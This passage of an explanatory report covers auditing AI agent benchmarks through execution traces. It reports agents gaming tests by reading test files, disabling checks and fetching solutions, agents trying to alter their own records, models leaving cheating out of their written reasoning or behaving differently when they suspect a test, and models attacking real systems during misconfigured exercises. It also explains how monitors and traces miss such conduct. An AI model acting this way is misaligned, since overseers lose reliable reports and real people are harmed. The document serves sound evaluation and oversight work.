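| Ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer | 8 | The instructions don't specify which reservation to cancel |
| Error in the database, tools or grading | 8 | The tool for changing cabin changes only the price |

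After the researchers removed these 25 tasks, the agents' average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Their average on the faulty tasks must have been about 1.6%, since 40.0 and 1.6 average to 20.8.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the faulty tasks had hidden about half of the agents' capability. The claim that they hid some capability is convincing, because an agent can hardly be blamed for failing when a tool is broken, but the amount is less certain. Removing any group of tasks that agents nearly always fail will raise the average, and the search for faults began with such tasks. The agents might score more or less than 40% on the 25 faulty tasks if somebody repaired them. The judges' rubric covered only failed runs, so the judges could not find tasks that let bad runs pass, such as the corrupt successes that Cao and colleagues counted.

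Real customers may push for exceptions more often than simulated ones, so the researchers tested whether capability implies usefulness on the 13 sound tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. A model judge counted how often the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Pass^5 already penalises an improper refund, because the agent fails the database check, but it doesn't distinguish this failure from a harmless one, such as refusing a request that the agent should have granted.

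Both models are old, and 13 tasks is a small sample. The judge's rubric also identifies persuasion mainly by timing, based on whether the agent broke the policy in the way the customer wanted after the customer pushed. An agent that would have paid anyone who asked would therefore also count as persuaded. The airline could distinguish persuasion from this general willingness to pay by running the same requests with a customer who asks only once.

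### Two audits of the same tasks

Kirgis and colleagues learned after finishing that a group at Amazon had already done much the same work. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, a study of which steps matter most when agents fail, had flagged 24 of the 50 tasks. The nearly equal totals conceal some disagreement:

| | Flagged by Cuadron and colleagues | Not flagged by them |
|---|---|---|
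| Flagged by Kirgis and colleagues | 20 | 5 |
| Not flagged by them | 4 | 21 |

The two groups agreed on 41 tasks, or 82%, when chance alone would have produced agreement on about half. Cohen's kappa is 0.64.

Some of the disagreement arises because auditors must judge whether a vague request is a flaw in the test or a situation that a good agent should handle by asking a question. In two of the five tasks that only Kirgis and colleagues flagged, the simulated customer strayed from its instructions, which may not happen in every run. Some of the remaining disagreement probably arose because auditors missed faults. Kirgis and colleagues describe two tasks as having the same fault, but Cuadron and colleagues flagged only one of them.

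The nine disputed tasks can substantially change an agent's score. Suppose an agent passes 10 of the 21 tasks that neither group flagged, all four that only Cuadron and colleagues removed, and none of the five that only Kirgis and colleagues removed. It scores 14 out of 25 (56%) on Kirgis and colleagues' corrected benchmark and 10 out of 26 (38%) on Cuadron and colleagues'. This is an extreme case, but both lists are in use. Princeton University warns of known issues in 24 tasks on its page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, while its page *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out the problematic tasks and cites SABER. A corrected score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator specifies which tasks it covers.

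Two independent audits also allow a rough estimate of how many faulty tasks both missed. Kirgis and colleagues flagged 20 of the other group's 24 tasks, or 83%. If they caught 83% of all faulty tasks, the 25 they flagged imply a total of about 30, one more than the 29 the two groups found between them. The estimate is too low if both groups missed the same hard-to-spot faults, and too high if some flagged tasks are sound.

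The model judges were much less selective. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 92% of those on the list that Kirgis and colleagues compiled by hand, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 96% of those on the list. But the researchers considered about a third of the tasks GPT-5 flagged and a quarter of those Claude flagged to be sound. The judges are therefore useful for deciding which tasks to read first.

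### Agents that did not attempt the task

The AI Security Institute had a different reason to doubt its scores. Its 6,390 traces of models attempting hacking exercises include ten attempts by each model at each exercise. The models come from two unnamed developers, and the institute labels them A1 to A4 and B1 to B5 accordingly. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the exercises in at least one attempt.

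Message counts alone revealed a serious problem in B4's traces, about 30% of which were roughly 800 messages long. In these long traces, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this refusal in the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The AI Security Institute's shorter summary attributes a 10% refusal rate and a 30% rate of policy warnings to separate agents, but the full study attributes both to another model, B5.

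Other models started work, then stopped calling tools and declared the exercise impossible, asked for help or gave the user instructions. One wrote a long letter of resignation that began "My dearest friend". The scaffold told models to call a tool on every turn, but three models did so in fewer than 75% of their messages. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to "high".

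B4's refusals are missing data if the score is meant to measure how well the model can hack, but valid results if it is meant to measure what a user could get from the model with this prompt. The institute did not fix the problem and run the model again, so it can't tell whether B4 would have solved more exercises if it had tried.

The message counts cover every trace, but the evidence about giving up is more limited. The researchers read a selection of failed traces from ten exercises. They then had GPT-4.1 scan a small sample and only spot-checked its answers. Scanning ten failed traces from each model cost about £30 for each statement they searched for. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 traces would cost about £2,100 per statement, and probably less, because failed traces tend to be the longest.

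### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, at a cost of about $40,000. They used Docent to search the traces from four of the benchmarks for events such as shortcuts, violated instructions and failed tool calls.

On AssistantBench, a set of web research questions, the auditors found eight cases in which an agent came across the benchmark's answers online. In at least two of them, the agent kept working without using the answers. On CORE-Bench, some agents that couldn't run a paper's code guessed the result or inserted plausible numbers by hand.

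The τ-bench airline traces contained expensive mistakes. One agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. Another refunded $200 when its instructions allowed $100. Both runs scored zero, the same score an agent would have received for apologising and doing nothing.

These traces also revealed a fault in the test. The agent came from the benchmark's official repository, and the worked examples in its prompt included actual test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 on these runs before they noticed, and they discarded the scores. The wrong charges are still informative, since seeing some test tasks in advance should, if anything, have made the agent's work easier.

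To validate the automated search, people checked samples of the traces that it had flagged:

| Benchmark | Label | Flags checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | broke an instruction | 49 | 87% |
| CORE-Bench | verified its own work | 31 | 100% |
| τ-bench airline | used the right tool with a wrong argument | 36 | 94% |

Most flags were correct, but none of the three labels checked concerned shortcuts, so the accuracy of the search for shortcuts is unknown. People read only flagged traces, so the number of missed cases is also unknown. Kapoor and colleagues say they measured only precision because misses are much harder to find in long, complicated traces.

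They also compared failed and successful runs, as the fourth principle recommends:

| Benchmark | Event | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | barrier in the environment, such as a browser crash | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| CORE-Bench | broke an instruction | 62.8% | 28.1% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | failed tool call | 97.7% | 100% |

In SciCode, every successful run had a tool error, as did almost every failed run. Someone who read only the failed runs might blame the errors for the failures. The AssistantBench contrast is weaker than it looks, because the rubric reserved this label for runs that ended without a final answer, and such runs could hardly succeed.

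### Cheating in the government's own tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, searched its old traces for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice. They distinguish between finding a solution that should not have been available and satisfying the automatic grader without doing the task. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

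| Benchmark | What the agent did | Share of traces, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | looked up the solution online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | looked up a later version of the software | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | disabled checks or wrote code that only satisfied the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | took down the target by a route other than the intended flaw | 4.8% |

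People confirmed every case, but the search could have missed others, so the percentages are minimums. They are also averages over several models. CAISI reports that all the cases in the third row came from one model, o4-mini, on 5 of its 498 tasks (1%). On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so those cases are evidence of faults in the tasks at least as much as of a tendency in any model.

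Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Models often guessed at the secret string that marks a solved Cybench challenge, but never correctly. Some edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the grader restores the tests before it runs them. These attempts don't inflate scores, but they matter to anyone who plans to use the same model where nothing restores the files.

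The search also revealed problems with CAISI's own instructions. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the instructions for Cybench had not forbidden agents to look up solutions. Those for CVE-Bench forbade looking up "any additional information" about a flaw, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download and inspect the software. After CAISI rewrote the rules, its review tool raised fewer false alarms. The tool also became more reliable when it received each task's intended solution, since departures from that solution are hard to recognise without knowing it.

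### Shortcuts on public leaderboards

The company that submits an agent to a public leaderboard can also be responsible for a shortcut. In 2026, Stein, Brown and colleagues audited traces from several public benchmarks. They found that the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, had read test files in 415 of 429 traces.

Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that the submitter had uploaded each task's tests as part of the agent's setup. The submitter called this an accident. The organisers removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit. They also removed an agent that carried encrypted solutions inside its program, and set a third agent's scores to zero in the trials where it had fetched solutions from the internet.

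The organisers define reward hacking as a model exploiting a loophole, and cheating as a submitter altering the benchmark or giving the agent information about specific tasks. A trace can show that the agent opened a test file, but usually not whether somebody put it there deliberately. It also can't show what the agent would have scored without the file, so the audit gave good reason to remove the entry but could not supply a corrected score. Terminal-Bench now requires traces for all passing trials and uses a model to review them, and submitters can challenge its findings.

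Estimates of how often agents take shortcuts vary widely. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that Stein, Brown and colleagues found 16 shortcuts among 464 successful Cybench traces, or 3.4%, about eleven times CAISI's figure of 0.3% for the same benchmark. Much of this gap may arise because CAISI divided by all traces, including failures. If a tenth of its runs had succeeded, its rate would be 3% of the successes. *Every Model Cheats* also cites an analysis of SWE-bench Pro in which 18–25% of the passes by Claude Opus models came from fixes that the agents found in the software's version history. No single rate applies to agents in general, because the rate depends on which answers the agent can reach, which model is tested and what the auditor counts as a shortcut.

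*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) recommends separating three questions that people often combine: whether solutions were available when the model was trained, whether the agent could reach them during the test, and whether the harness itself put them in a prompt. The paper applies this approach to SWE-bench Verified and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and finds many susceptible tests but fewer confirmed incidents. Traces are good evidence on the second and third questions but contain little about the first, because a model that remembers a solution from training doesn't need to look it up.

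### Cases that the auditors missed

An audit that checks only flagged traces gives a minimum error rate, because the scanner may miss some errors. Suppose the airline scans 10,000 traces for false statements to customers. If the scanner flags 100 traces and staff confirm 80 of them, at least 0.8% of all the traces contain a false statement.

Dubois and colleagues recommend also reading a sample of traces that the scanner did not flag, to estimate how many cases it missed. If staff read 300 of the 9,900 unflagged traces at random and find three false statements, the estimate is about 99 misses, which raises the total rate to about 1.8%. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the number of misses could plausibly be between about 20 and 290. Even if staff found none in the 300, there could still be almost 100 misses.

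This correction works only for a fault that somebody has thought to define. A search for false statements won't find customers who received two refunds. The correction also applies only to the traces from which staff drew the sample. Kapoor and colleagues searched four of their nine benchmarks, so their results don't show how common shortcuts were on the other five.

The AI developer Poolside reports in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used had loopholes. The company removed leaked software history from the affected tests, then searched its runs with a model judge and by hand, and found no significant reward hacking. Removing the leaked history is stronger evidence than the search, because it stops agents from using that history even if the judge would have missed them doing so.

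### Why a pattern in the traces is not a cause

On CORE-Bench, agents that recovered from a failed search for a file succeeded in 28.8% of runs, and the others in 9.7%. Stronger models may be better both at recovering and at everything else, and recovery may be easier on easier tasks, so teaching agents to search again might not triple the success rate. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether correcting a failure would have led to success or to the next error. Rerunning the tasks with the failures corrected could show which, but this was beyond the project's computing budget.

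Comparing whole benchmarks has the same weakness. According to *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, earlier researchers found that models name the right file to edit far more often on SWE-bench Verified than on software outside the benchmark. Models may remember the benchmark's bugs from training, but its creators chose bugs with clear descriptions, which would also make the right file easier to find.

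An audit can sometimes establish why an agent failed a task by inspecting the test as well as the trace. If the trace shows that the agent made the correct cancellation, and the grading code rejected it because of a type error, the reason for the failure is clear. The evidence is much weaker when the supposed cause is the agent's behaviour.

### Would better benchmarks be enough?

Kirgis and colleagues consider three objections to reading traces, one of which is that properly made benchmarks would make it unnecessary. They reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks grow longer and agents more capable.

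This objection is stronger than the reply suggests, because people can find many faults without traces. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re used automated checks and a model judge to find defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, then released a repaired version. Scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, while the ranking hardly changed (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958). Because they repaired the tasks instead of just deleting them, this is better evidence of how much the faults had lowered scores than the doubled pass^5 on the airline tasks. In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) offer guidelines for benchmark designers. Applying them to CVE-Bench reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33%.

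Traces aren't always necessary to detect cheating either. *Every Model Cheats* describes coding tasks that other researchers had deliberately made impossible to solve within the specification. Passing such a task implies a shortcut, so the score alone measures how often an agent takes one.

But careful design has not been sufficient so far. According to *every benchmark is broken*, the designers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 gave each task an average of three hours of human review and used an agent to look for ways to cheat. The benchmark still had 28 defective tasks. Better tasks would also not have stopped a submitter from uploading the tests with its agent. Designers learn about some loopholes only when an agent uses one and somebody reads the trace. Reading traces is therefore best seen as part of maintaining a benchmark. The need for it should shrink as the tasks improve, but it will probably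 not disappear.

A more practical objection is that long traces are expensive to read, and the money might be better spent on more runs or more tasks. Kirgis and colleagues, who raise this objection alongside the regress problem of using one model to judge another, reply that a close reading of a few traces usually reveals more than additional runs. The leaked test tasks support their reply, since more runs with the same agent would have made a meaningless score more precise, whereas reading a few early traces might have saved most of the $1,000.

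### Do only outcomes matter?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will do elsewhere, and that a success that depends on a quirk of the test predicts very little. This is their answer to the remaining objection, that evaluators should not dictate the route because an agent that reaches the right result in an unexpected way has still shown a real ability. They say this objection confuses using an agent with testing one.

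An agent that passes an airline customer-service benchmark by finding the answer key has not shown that it can handle customers' requests, because it won't have an answer key at work. The case for accepting a shortcut is stronger when the agent could also use it at work. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes an agent that had to reproduce a graphics program, found a similar one on its author's website, and used it for inspiration without copying it directly. Poolside declines to call this cheating outright, because recognising that a problem resembles a solved one is an important skill for programmers.

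A good test of a shortcut is whether it would work outside the benchmark and whether the employer would allow it there. Looking up a similar program often passes this test, but reading the grader's files never does. Skipping the policy check before a refund would usually work at a real airline, but the airline would not allow it.

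## What the trace leaves out

An auditor who reads every trace can still be wrong about what an agent did, because traces omit some events. Suppose the airline's refund tool sends a payment request, gets no answer for two seconds and sends it again. The tool's own code handles the retry, so the agent's software emits one `issue_refund` span with the result "accepted", although the payment system has received two requests and may pay the customer twice, for a total of $480. A more complete trace would show both requests. It would not help when the agent gives an incomplete account of its own conduct, and the airline then needs independent evidence of what the agent changed. It also would not help if the agent behaved well because it suspected a test, which is a reason to make tests more like real use.

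### What developers record

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. Sixteen of them propose ways to record agent runs, and most of those put the recording code inside the agent's own software, as OpenTelemetry instrumentation does. These methods generally capture single model calls and tool calls well, including inputs and results, but are less consistent in recording how agents are connected, what an agent had permission to do, and why it acted.

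If the airline's assistant hands refunds to a second agent without passing on its trace ID, both agents may produce detailed traces, but an evaluator may not be able to tell which conversation led to which refund.

Permissions are easy to overlook because they rarely appear in the call. The refund trace shows that the agent paid out $240. If the airline limited unsupervised refunds to $100 at the time and has since raised the limit, nobody reading the trace can tell that the agent exceeded its authority. To make this detectable, the developers would have to record with each call the limit that applied.

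Reasons are harder still to record, since software can capture them only if the model writes them down. Watson, one system in the survey, tries to reconstruct an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. The result may help a developer looking for a fault, but it is an inference rather than a record of what the agent wrote.

The survey left out industrial documentation and papers that only introduce a tool, so these findings describe what researchers have built. Companies may record more about permissions than the 16 studies suggest, because auditors ask for that information, and less about inputs and results, because the standard tool span omits them by default.

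### Observing the agent from outside

The alternative is to record activity at the system boundary, where the agent's software has to call on something else to act. The logging survey describes AgentSight, which places probes at two such points on the agent's machine.

AgentSight monitors agents from the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program must make a request to the kernel to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. AgentSight uses eBPF, a technology for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel, to record these requests without changing the agent. But messages between the agent and its model are already encrypted when they reach the kernel, so AgentSight uses a second probe to read their text at the SSL interface, where software encrypts outgoing messages and decrypts incoming ones.

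Take a coding agent that runs a project's tests. Its trace contains one tool call and the output "all tests passed". The test script, however, may have done other things that it did not print:

| Event | Instrumentation inside the agent | Probes on the agent's machine |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks to run the tests | recorded, with the task and turn | recorded, as text in a message |
| The test script deletes a folder | only if the script reports it | recorded |
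| The test script contacts an outside server | only if the script reports it | recorded |
| Which user's task the script was serving | recorded | not directly |
| A database changes on another machine | only the reply to the tool | only the traffic to and from that machine |

The main advantage of the probes is that they don't depend on a developer remembering to instrument each tool. They would show the airline's second payment request, or at least a second burst of traffic to the payment system. They can't show whether the payment system paid twice, because that happens on a machine they don't cover. For the same reason, they can't show what happens inside a web search that runs on a model provider's servers.

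The two records are difficult to join because the kernel tracks processes, files and connections, but not customers or tasks. Suppose one process on the airline's server is handling two conversations when the kernel probe records two connections to the payment system, two seconds apart. The agent's trace shows an `issue_refund` call in the first conversation. The second connection could be a retry of that refund or a status query for the other customer. If the SSL probe captured the request, the booking code might show which customer it was for. The record of a deleted folder usually has no such code, so the evaluator has to match the deletion to a tool call by its timing and by which process started which. Timing becomes less useful as more agents run at once. Passing a trace ID along would solve the problem, but uninstrumented software doesn't pass one on.

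Only a few designs attempt the join. The survey cites four that record at a boundary, including AgentSight, and two that combine such records with context from inside the agent. Another of the four intercepts calls at a shared gateway between agents and outside services, and links each action to the permission behind it. A gateway would suit the airline better than kernel probes, because the airline could send every refund through it and store the conversation ID and the refund limit there. But a gateway records only the traffic that passes through it, so the airline would also have to block every other route to the payment system.

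### Where a result came from

Even when a trace records every event and joins them correctly, an evaluator may not know what a statement or action is based on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between two easily confused questions, what influenced a result and what evidence supports it.

Execution provenance represents a run as a graph. The nodes are pieces of information, such as tool results and claims, and steps, such as tool calls. The links between them have types, including causal and procedural ones. Evidence tracing is a narrower view of the same graph. It drops the causal and procedural links and keeps those that show one item supporting, contradicting, invalidating or supplying the content of another. Two runs that took different routes can therefore look identical in the narrower view.

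Suppose the airline's agent had correctly told the customer, "Your fare is fully refundable because you bought it today." The first `get_booking` result supports the purchase date, but nothing in the trace supports the refund rule, because the agent never looked it up.

Suppose the agent keeps notes from earlier conversations, and one note wrongly says that basic fares are always refundable. If the agent relies on that note to refund a two-day-old ticket, the note causes the refund but does not justify it. A developer who wants to prevent such refunds needs to trace them to the note, while an auditor checking whether the refund was proper needs to know that no valid rule supports it.

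An agent might copy a sentence from the rules for business fares and apply it to a basic fare. The sentence would pass a check that every claim has a source, because software could trace it to a real page on the airline's website. The framework adds only a "candidate" link when content has flowed from a source to a claim but nobody has recorded whether the source supports or invalidates the claim. The exact matches that AgentTrails uses to connect calls are this weaker kind of evidence. Someone still has to read the page and decide whether it covers basic fares.

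The survey found no benchmark in its catalogue that tests the whole chain, and few works that report protecting traces against later changes. The researchers collected 71 works by following citations from 15 starting points and classified them without an independent second coder. They warn that a work's absence from their tables is not evidence that it doesn't exist.

Protection against changes matters most when an agent can reach its own records. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, says OpenAI reported that agents built on GPT-6 Astra had tried to alter their records. The agents' reasoning remained visible, and the outside evaluator METR found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in altering its reasoning. A common safeguard stores a short code with each entry, computed from that entry and the one before, and keeps a copy of the latest code where the agent can't reach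 it. Editing an old entry then breaks the chain of codes. This method can't show that the entries were accurate or complete when the software wrote them.

### Conduct that agents don't disclose

To find out whether an agent broke a rule, an evaluator might look for an admission in its reasoning or ask it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tried both with models that had attempted to cheat in its hacking exercises. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models did not consistently acknowledge the conduct when asked, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some that acknowledged it said it was allowed, and they may have misunderstood the rules.

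The written reasoning was often no more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of its cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Opus 4.7 can vary how much reasoning it writes before each action, and the 87% mainly reflects missing text. GPT-5.6 Sol's 40% is more troubling for evaluators who read reasoning to find misconduct, because they would have had text to read and found nothing wrong in it.

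Both figures come from hacking exercises, so they aren't general rates of concealment or direct evidence about refunds. A model may also leave an action unexplained because it seems routine, rather than to hide it. The figures include only the cheating that AISI detected, and cheating is harder to detect when the reasoning gives no hint of it, so the true share of undisclosed cases is probably higher.

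AISI also saw models consider whether an action would count as cheating and then take it. The Decoder describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol questioned whether using a particular interface would break the rules, then chose a different prohibited action. A judge that treated this doubt as a sign of good behaviour would have been wrong. Judges made a similar mistake when researchers rewrote agents' reasoning to sound better than their actions.

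Written reasoning may become less informative as models need less of it. 凤凰网 reports AISI's finding that, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models leave content out unasked. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Pachocki (2026) uses similar measures and calls them imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

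Actions are better evidence, and CAISI's confirmed cases of cheating likewise rest on what agents did. But a trace can also mislead a reader about what an agent's actions mean. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests had been misconfigured and were connected to the open internet. A reader who believed the instructions in the trace would have mistaken an attack on a real company for an exercise.

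Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 traces from tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It missed the fourth because it did not realize that another set of tests also had internet access. It later searched about 481 million traces for signs such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It was stronger than the first because it did not depend on knowing which tests had internet access.

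AISI discovered a separate incident through evidence outside the traces. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems during a routine hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* says the investigation found agents taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The network data gave staff a reason to read the traces but did not explain the agents' conduct.

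For the airline, the equivalent is to compare the traces with the payment system's accounts each day. If the traces contain 200 refunds worth $48,000 and the payment system has paid out $48,480, something is missing from the traces. Two refunds of $240 that the tool sent twice would produce this difference. The comparison works whether or not the agent mentioned the payments, but it would miss a wrong refund that is recorded accurately in both places.

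### When the agent suspects a test

A complete trace, with independent evidence of the effects of the agent's actions, can establish how the agent behaved in a test. The airline wants to know how the agent will behave with customers, which may be different if the agent recognises when it is being tested.

AISI tracks this in its work on models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports. Anthropic says that the model voices such suspicion more often than the company's other recent models, and that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives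 with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

A trace records only what happened in one run. If the airline's agent writes "this may be a test" and then checks the refund rules, the trace can't show whether the agent would have checked them if it hadn't suspected a test.

Comparing traces doesn't establish whether suspicion changes the agent's behavior. Suppose that in 100 test runs the agent voices suspicion in 60 and checks the policy in 57 of those, or 95%. In the other 40 runs it checks the policy 30 times, or 75%. Suspicion may not be the cause of this 20-point difference, because the requests that look artificial may also be the simple ones, where the agent would have checked the policy anyway. The agent may also have suspected a test in some of the 40 runs without saying so. At the rate AISI observed, the comparison would hardly be possible, since only about four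 runs in 100 would remain without suspicion.

Models are known to sometimes suspect that they are being tested without saying so. Anthropic describes test awareness in the earlier Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized". For Mythos 5.2, it examined the model's internal activity as well as its text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of the traces from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests scored at least 6 out of 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the internal measurements tied the awareness to a choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

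This is a stricter standard than the 96%, which counts any run where the model considered the possibility, and the two figures come from different tests. It still doesn't show what the model would otherwise have chosen. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse awareness makes the model behave. The complaint is fair, because readers of the 43% figure need that estimate to decide how much to discount the good results.

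A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through the software they relied on. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that nothing was real. If an airline excused an improper refund because the agent had written "these are probably test customers", it would be relying on the agent to tell test customers from real ones.

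To measure how an agent's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that suspicion and run the agent again. They can remove clues from the test or steer the model, which means altering its internal activity to weaken its representation of being tested. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals for this purpose, and notes that such steering was part of the work on Claude Mythos Preview. Steering may also disturb other behaviour, so researchers should compare its effects with those of an unrelated change of similar size to the model's internal activity. An airline that rents a model through the internet usually can't steer it.

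The developers can make their tests more realistic. A test is easy to tell from a working airline if every customer in the database bought a ticket this morning and every tool answers instantly. The developers could start from real requests, replace the personal details, and keep the typing errors, duplicate bookings and slow replies. To check the result, they could mix equal numbers of test and real conversations and ask the model which are which. If it is right about half the time, it can't tell them apart. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both models' ability to tell tests from real use and their tendency to do so. The tendency matters separately because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it while working.

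The 96% would be less worrying if Mythos 5.2 suspected a test just as often when talking to real customers, because the test could then still predict its behaviour. The airline can partly check this by counting how often the agent voices suspicion in its live traces. If it does so in 96% of tests and 2% of real conversations, the test results deserve much less weight. Similar rates would be reassuring only about suspicion that the agent puts into words.

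## Agents in everyday use: live scoring, surveys and incidents

The airline can score how its agent handles real customers' requests, instead of making its tests more realistic. This is called online evaluation, as opposed to offline evaluation on a prepared set of tasks. However, nobody has worked out in advance how each conversation should end.

### Scoring conversations as they come in

Langfuse describes a routine along these lines:

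1. Software selects some of the live traces. The developer sets the sampling rate, mainly to limit the cost of the model judge.
2. Code checks run on every selected trace because they cost almost nothing. A judge reads a smaller share, and staff read the cases where the graders disagree or the judge is unsure.
3. Customers press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Langfuse's *Agent Evaluation* suggests using these votes to flag traces for review.
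4. An alert goes out when a score leaves its usual range or a particular event occurs.
5. Developers reproduce the failure in a test, fix it, and rerun that test before every later release.

Graders in step 2 can check whether a trace is consistent with itself and with the rules, even without a right answer to compare against. For example, they can check whether the refund equals the price in the booking lookup, whether a policy check came before the refund, and whether a tool result supports each statement to the customer.

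A judge can answer such questions only if it receives the evidence. Langfuse now recommends judges that each read one span, without the spans beneath it. To judge a whole run, the developer points the judge at the root span, which normally holds the request and the final reply. In the refund case, that judge would read that a customer wanted a refund and the agent had issued one, so it would probably pass the run. To catch the missing policy check, the developers would have to copy the list of tool calls onto the root span or use a code check.

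Looking for error messages takes even fewer resources, but it misses many failures. Phan and colleagues tested rules that mark a step as suspicious from its output alone. The rules flagged at least one step in 56.8% of the failed Magentic-One runs but in only 31.0% of the failed shop conversations, most of which had produced nothing that looked like an error.

An alert on a failure rate will often go off by chance if its threshold is too low. If 2% of the airline's conversations fail and staff or software grade 200 random ones every hour, about four failures an hour are expected. An alert set to go off at more than eight failures would do so by chance in about 2% of hours, or on almost four days in ten. Alerts on single events, such as a second refund for the same booking, don't have this problem. They suit expensive mistakes better, because a single one is enough to justify waking somebody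 up.

The tests from step 5 are good protection against old faults coming back, but they poorly measure how often the agent fails, because developers chose tests that the agent had failed and then worked on the agent until it passed them.

### Which conversations to read

What staff can conclude from conversations depends on how they choose them. Suppose the airline's agent has 10,000 conversations in a day and 200 go wrong. In 120 of these, the customer loses out, and a quarter of those customers complain. In the other 80, the agent pays a refund that isn't due, and nobody complains. Another 98 people complain although the agent did everything right.

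Staff who read all 128 complaints find 30 failures, or 23%. The true rate is 2%, but staff can't work that out from the complaints alone, because they would need to know what share of failures leads to a complaint. They would also never see an improper refund, since customers who receive one are more likely to press thumbs-up.

If staff instead read 500 conversations chosen at random, they would find about ten failures. That would put the estimated failure rate at 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.1% to 3.6%, provided the readers recognise every failure. If they notice only 80% of failures, finding ten would imply a rate of 2.5%.

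A random sample is inefficient for finding rare or expensive mistakes. Something that happens once in 10,000 conversations has about a one in 20 chance of appearing among the 500. The airline could therefore read more of the conversations that involve money and correct for this afterwards:

| Group | Conversations | Read | Failures found | Each one stands for | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
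| With a refund | 1,000 | 200 | 22 | 5 conversations | 110 |
| Without a refund | 9,000 | 100 | 1 | 90 conversations | 90 |

Adding up the failures gives 23 in 300, or 7.7%. Weighting each failure by the number of conversations it represents gives 200 in 10,000, the correct 2%. But this estimate is imprecise, because one conversation accounts for almost half of it. If staff had found two failures in the second group instead of one, the estimate would have been 2.9%.

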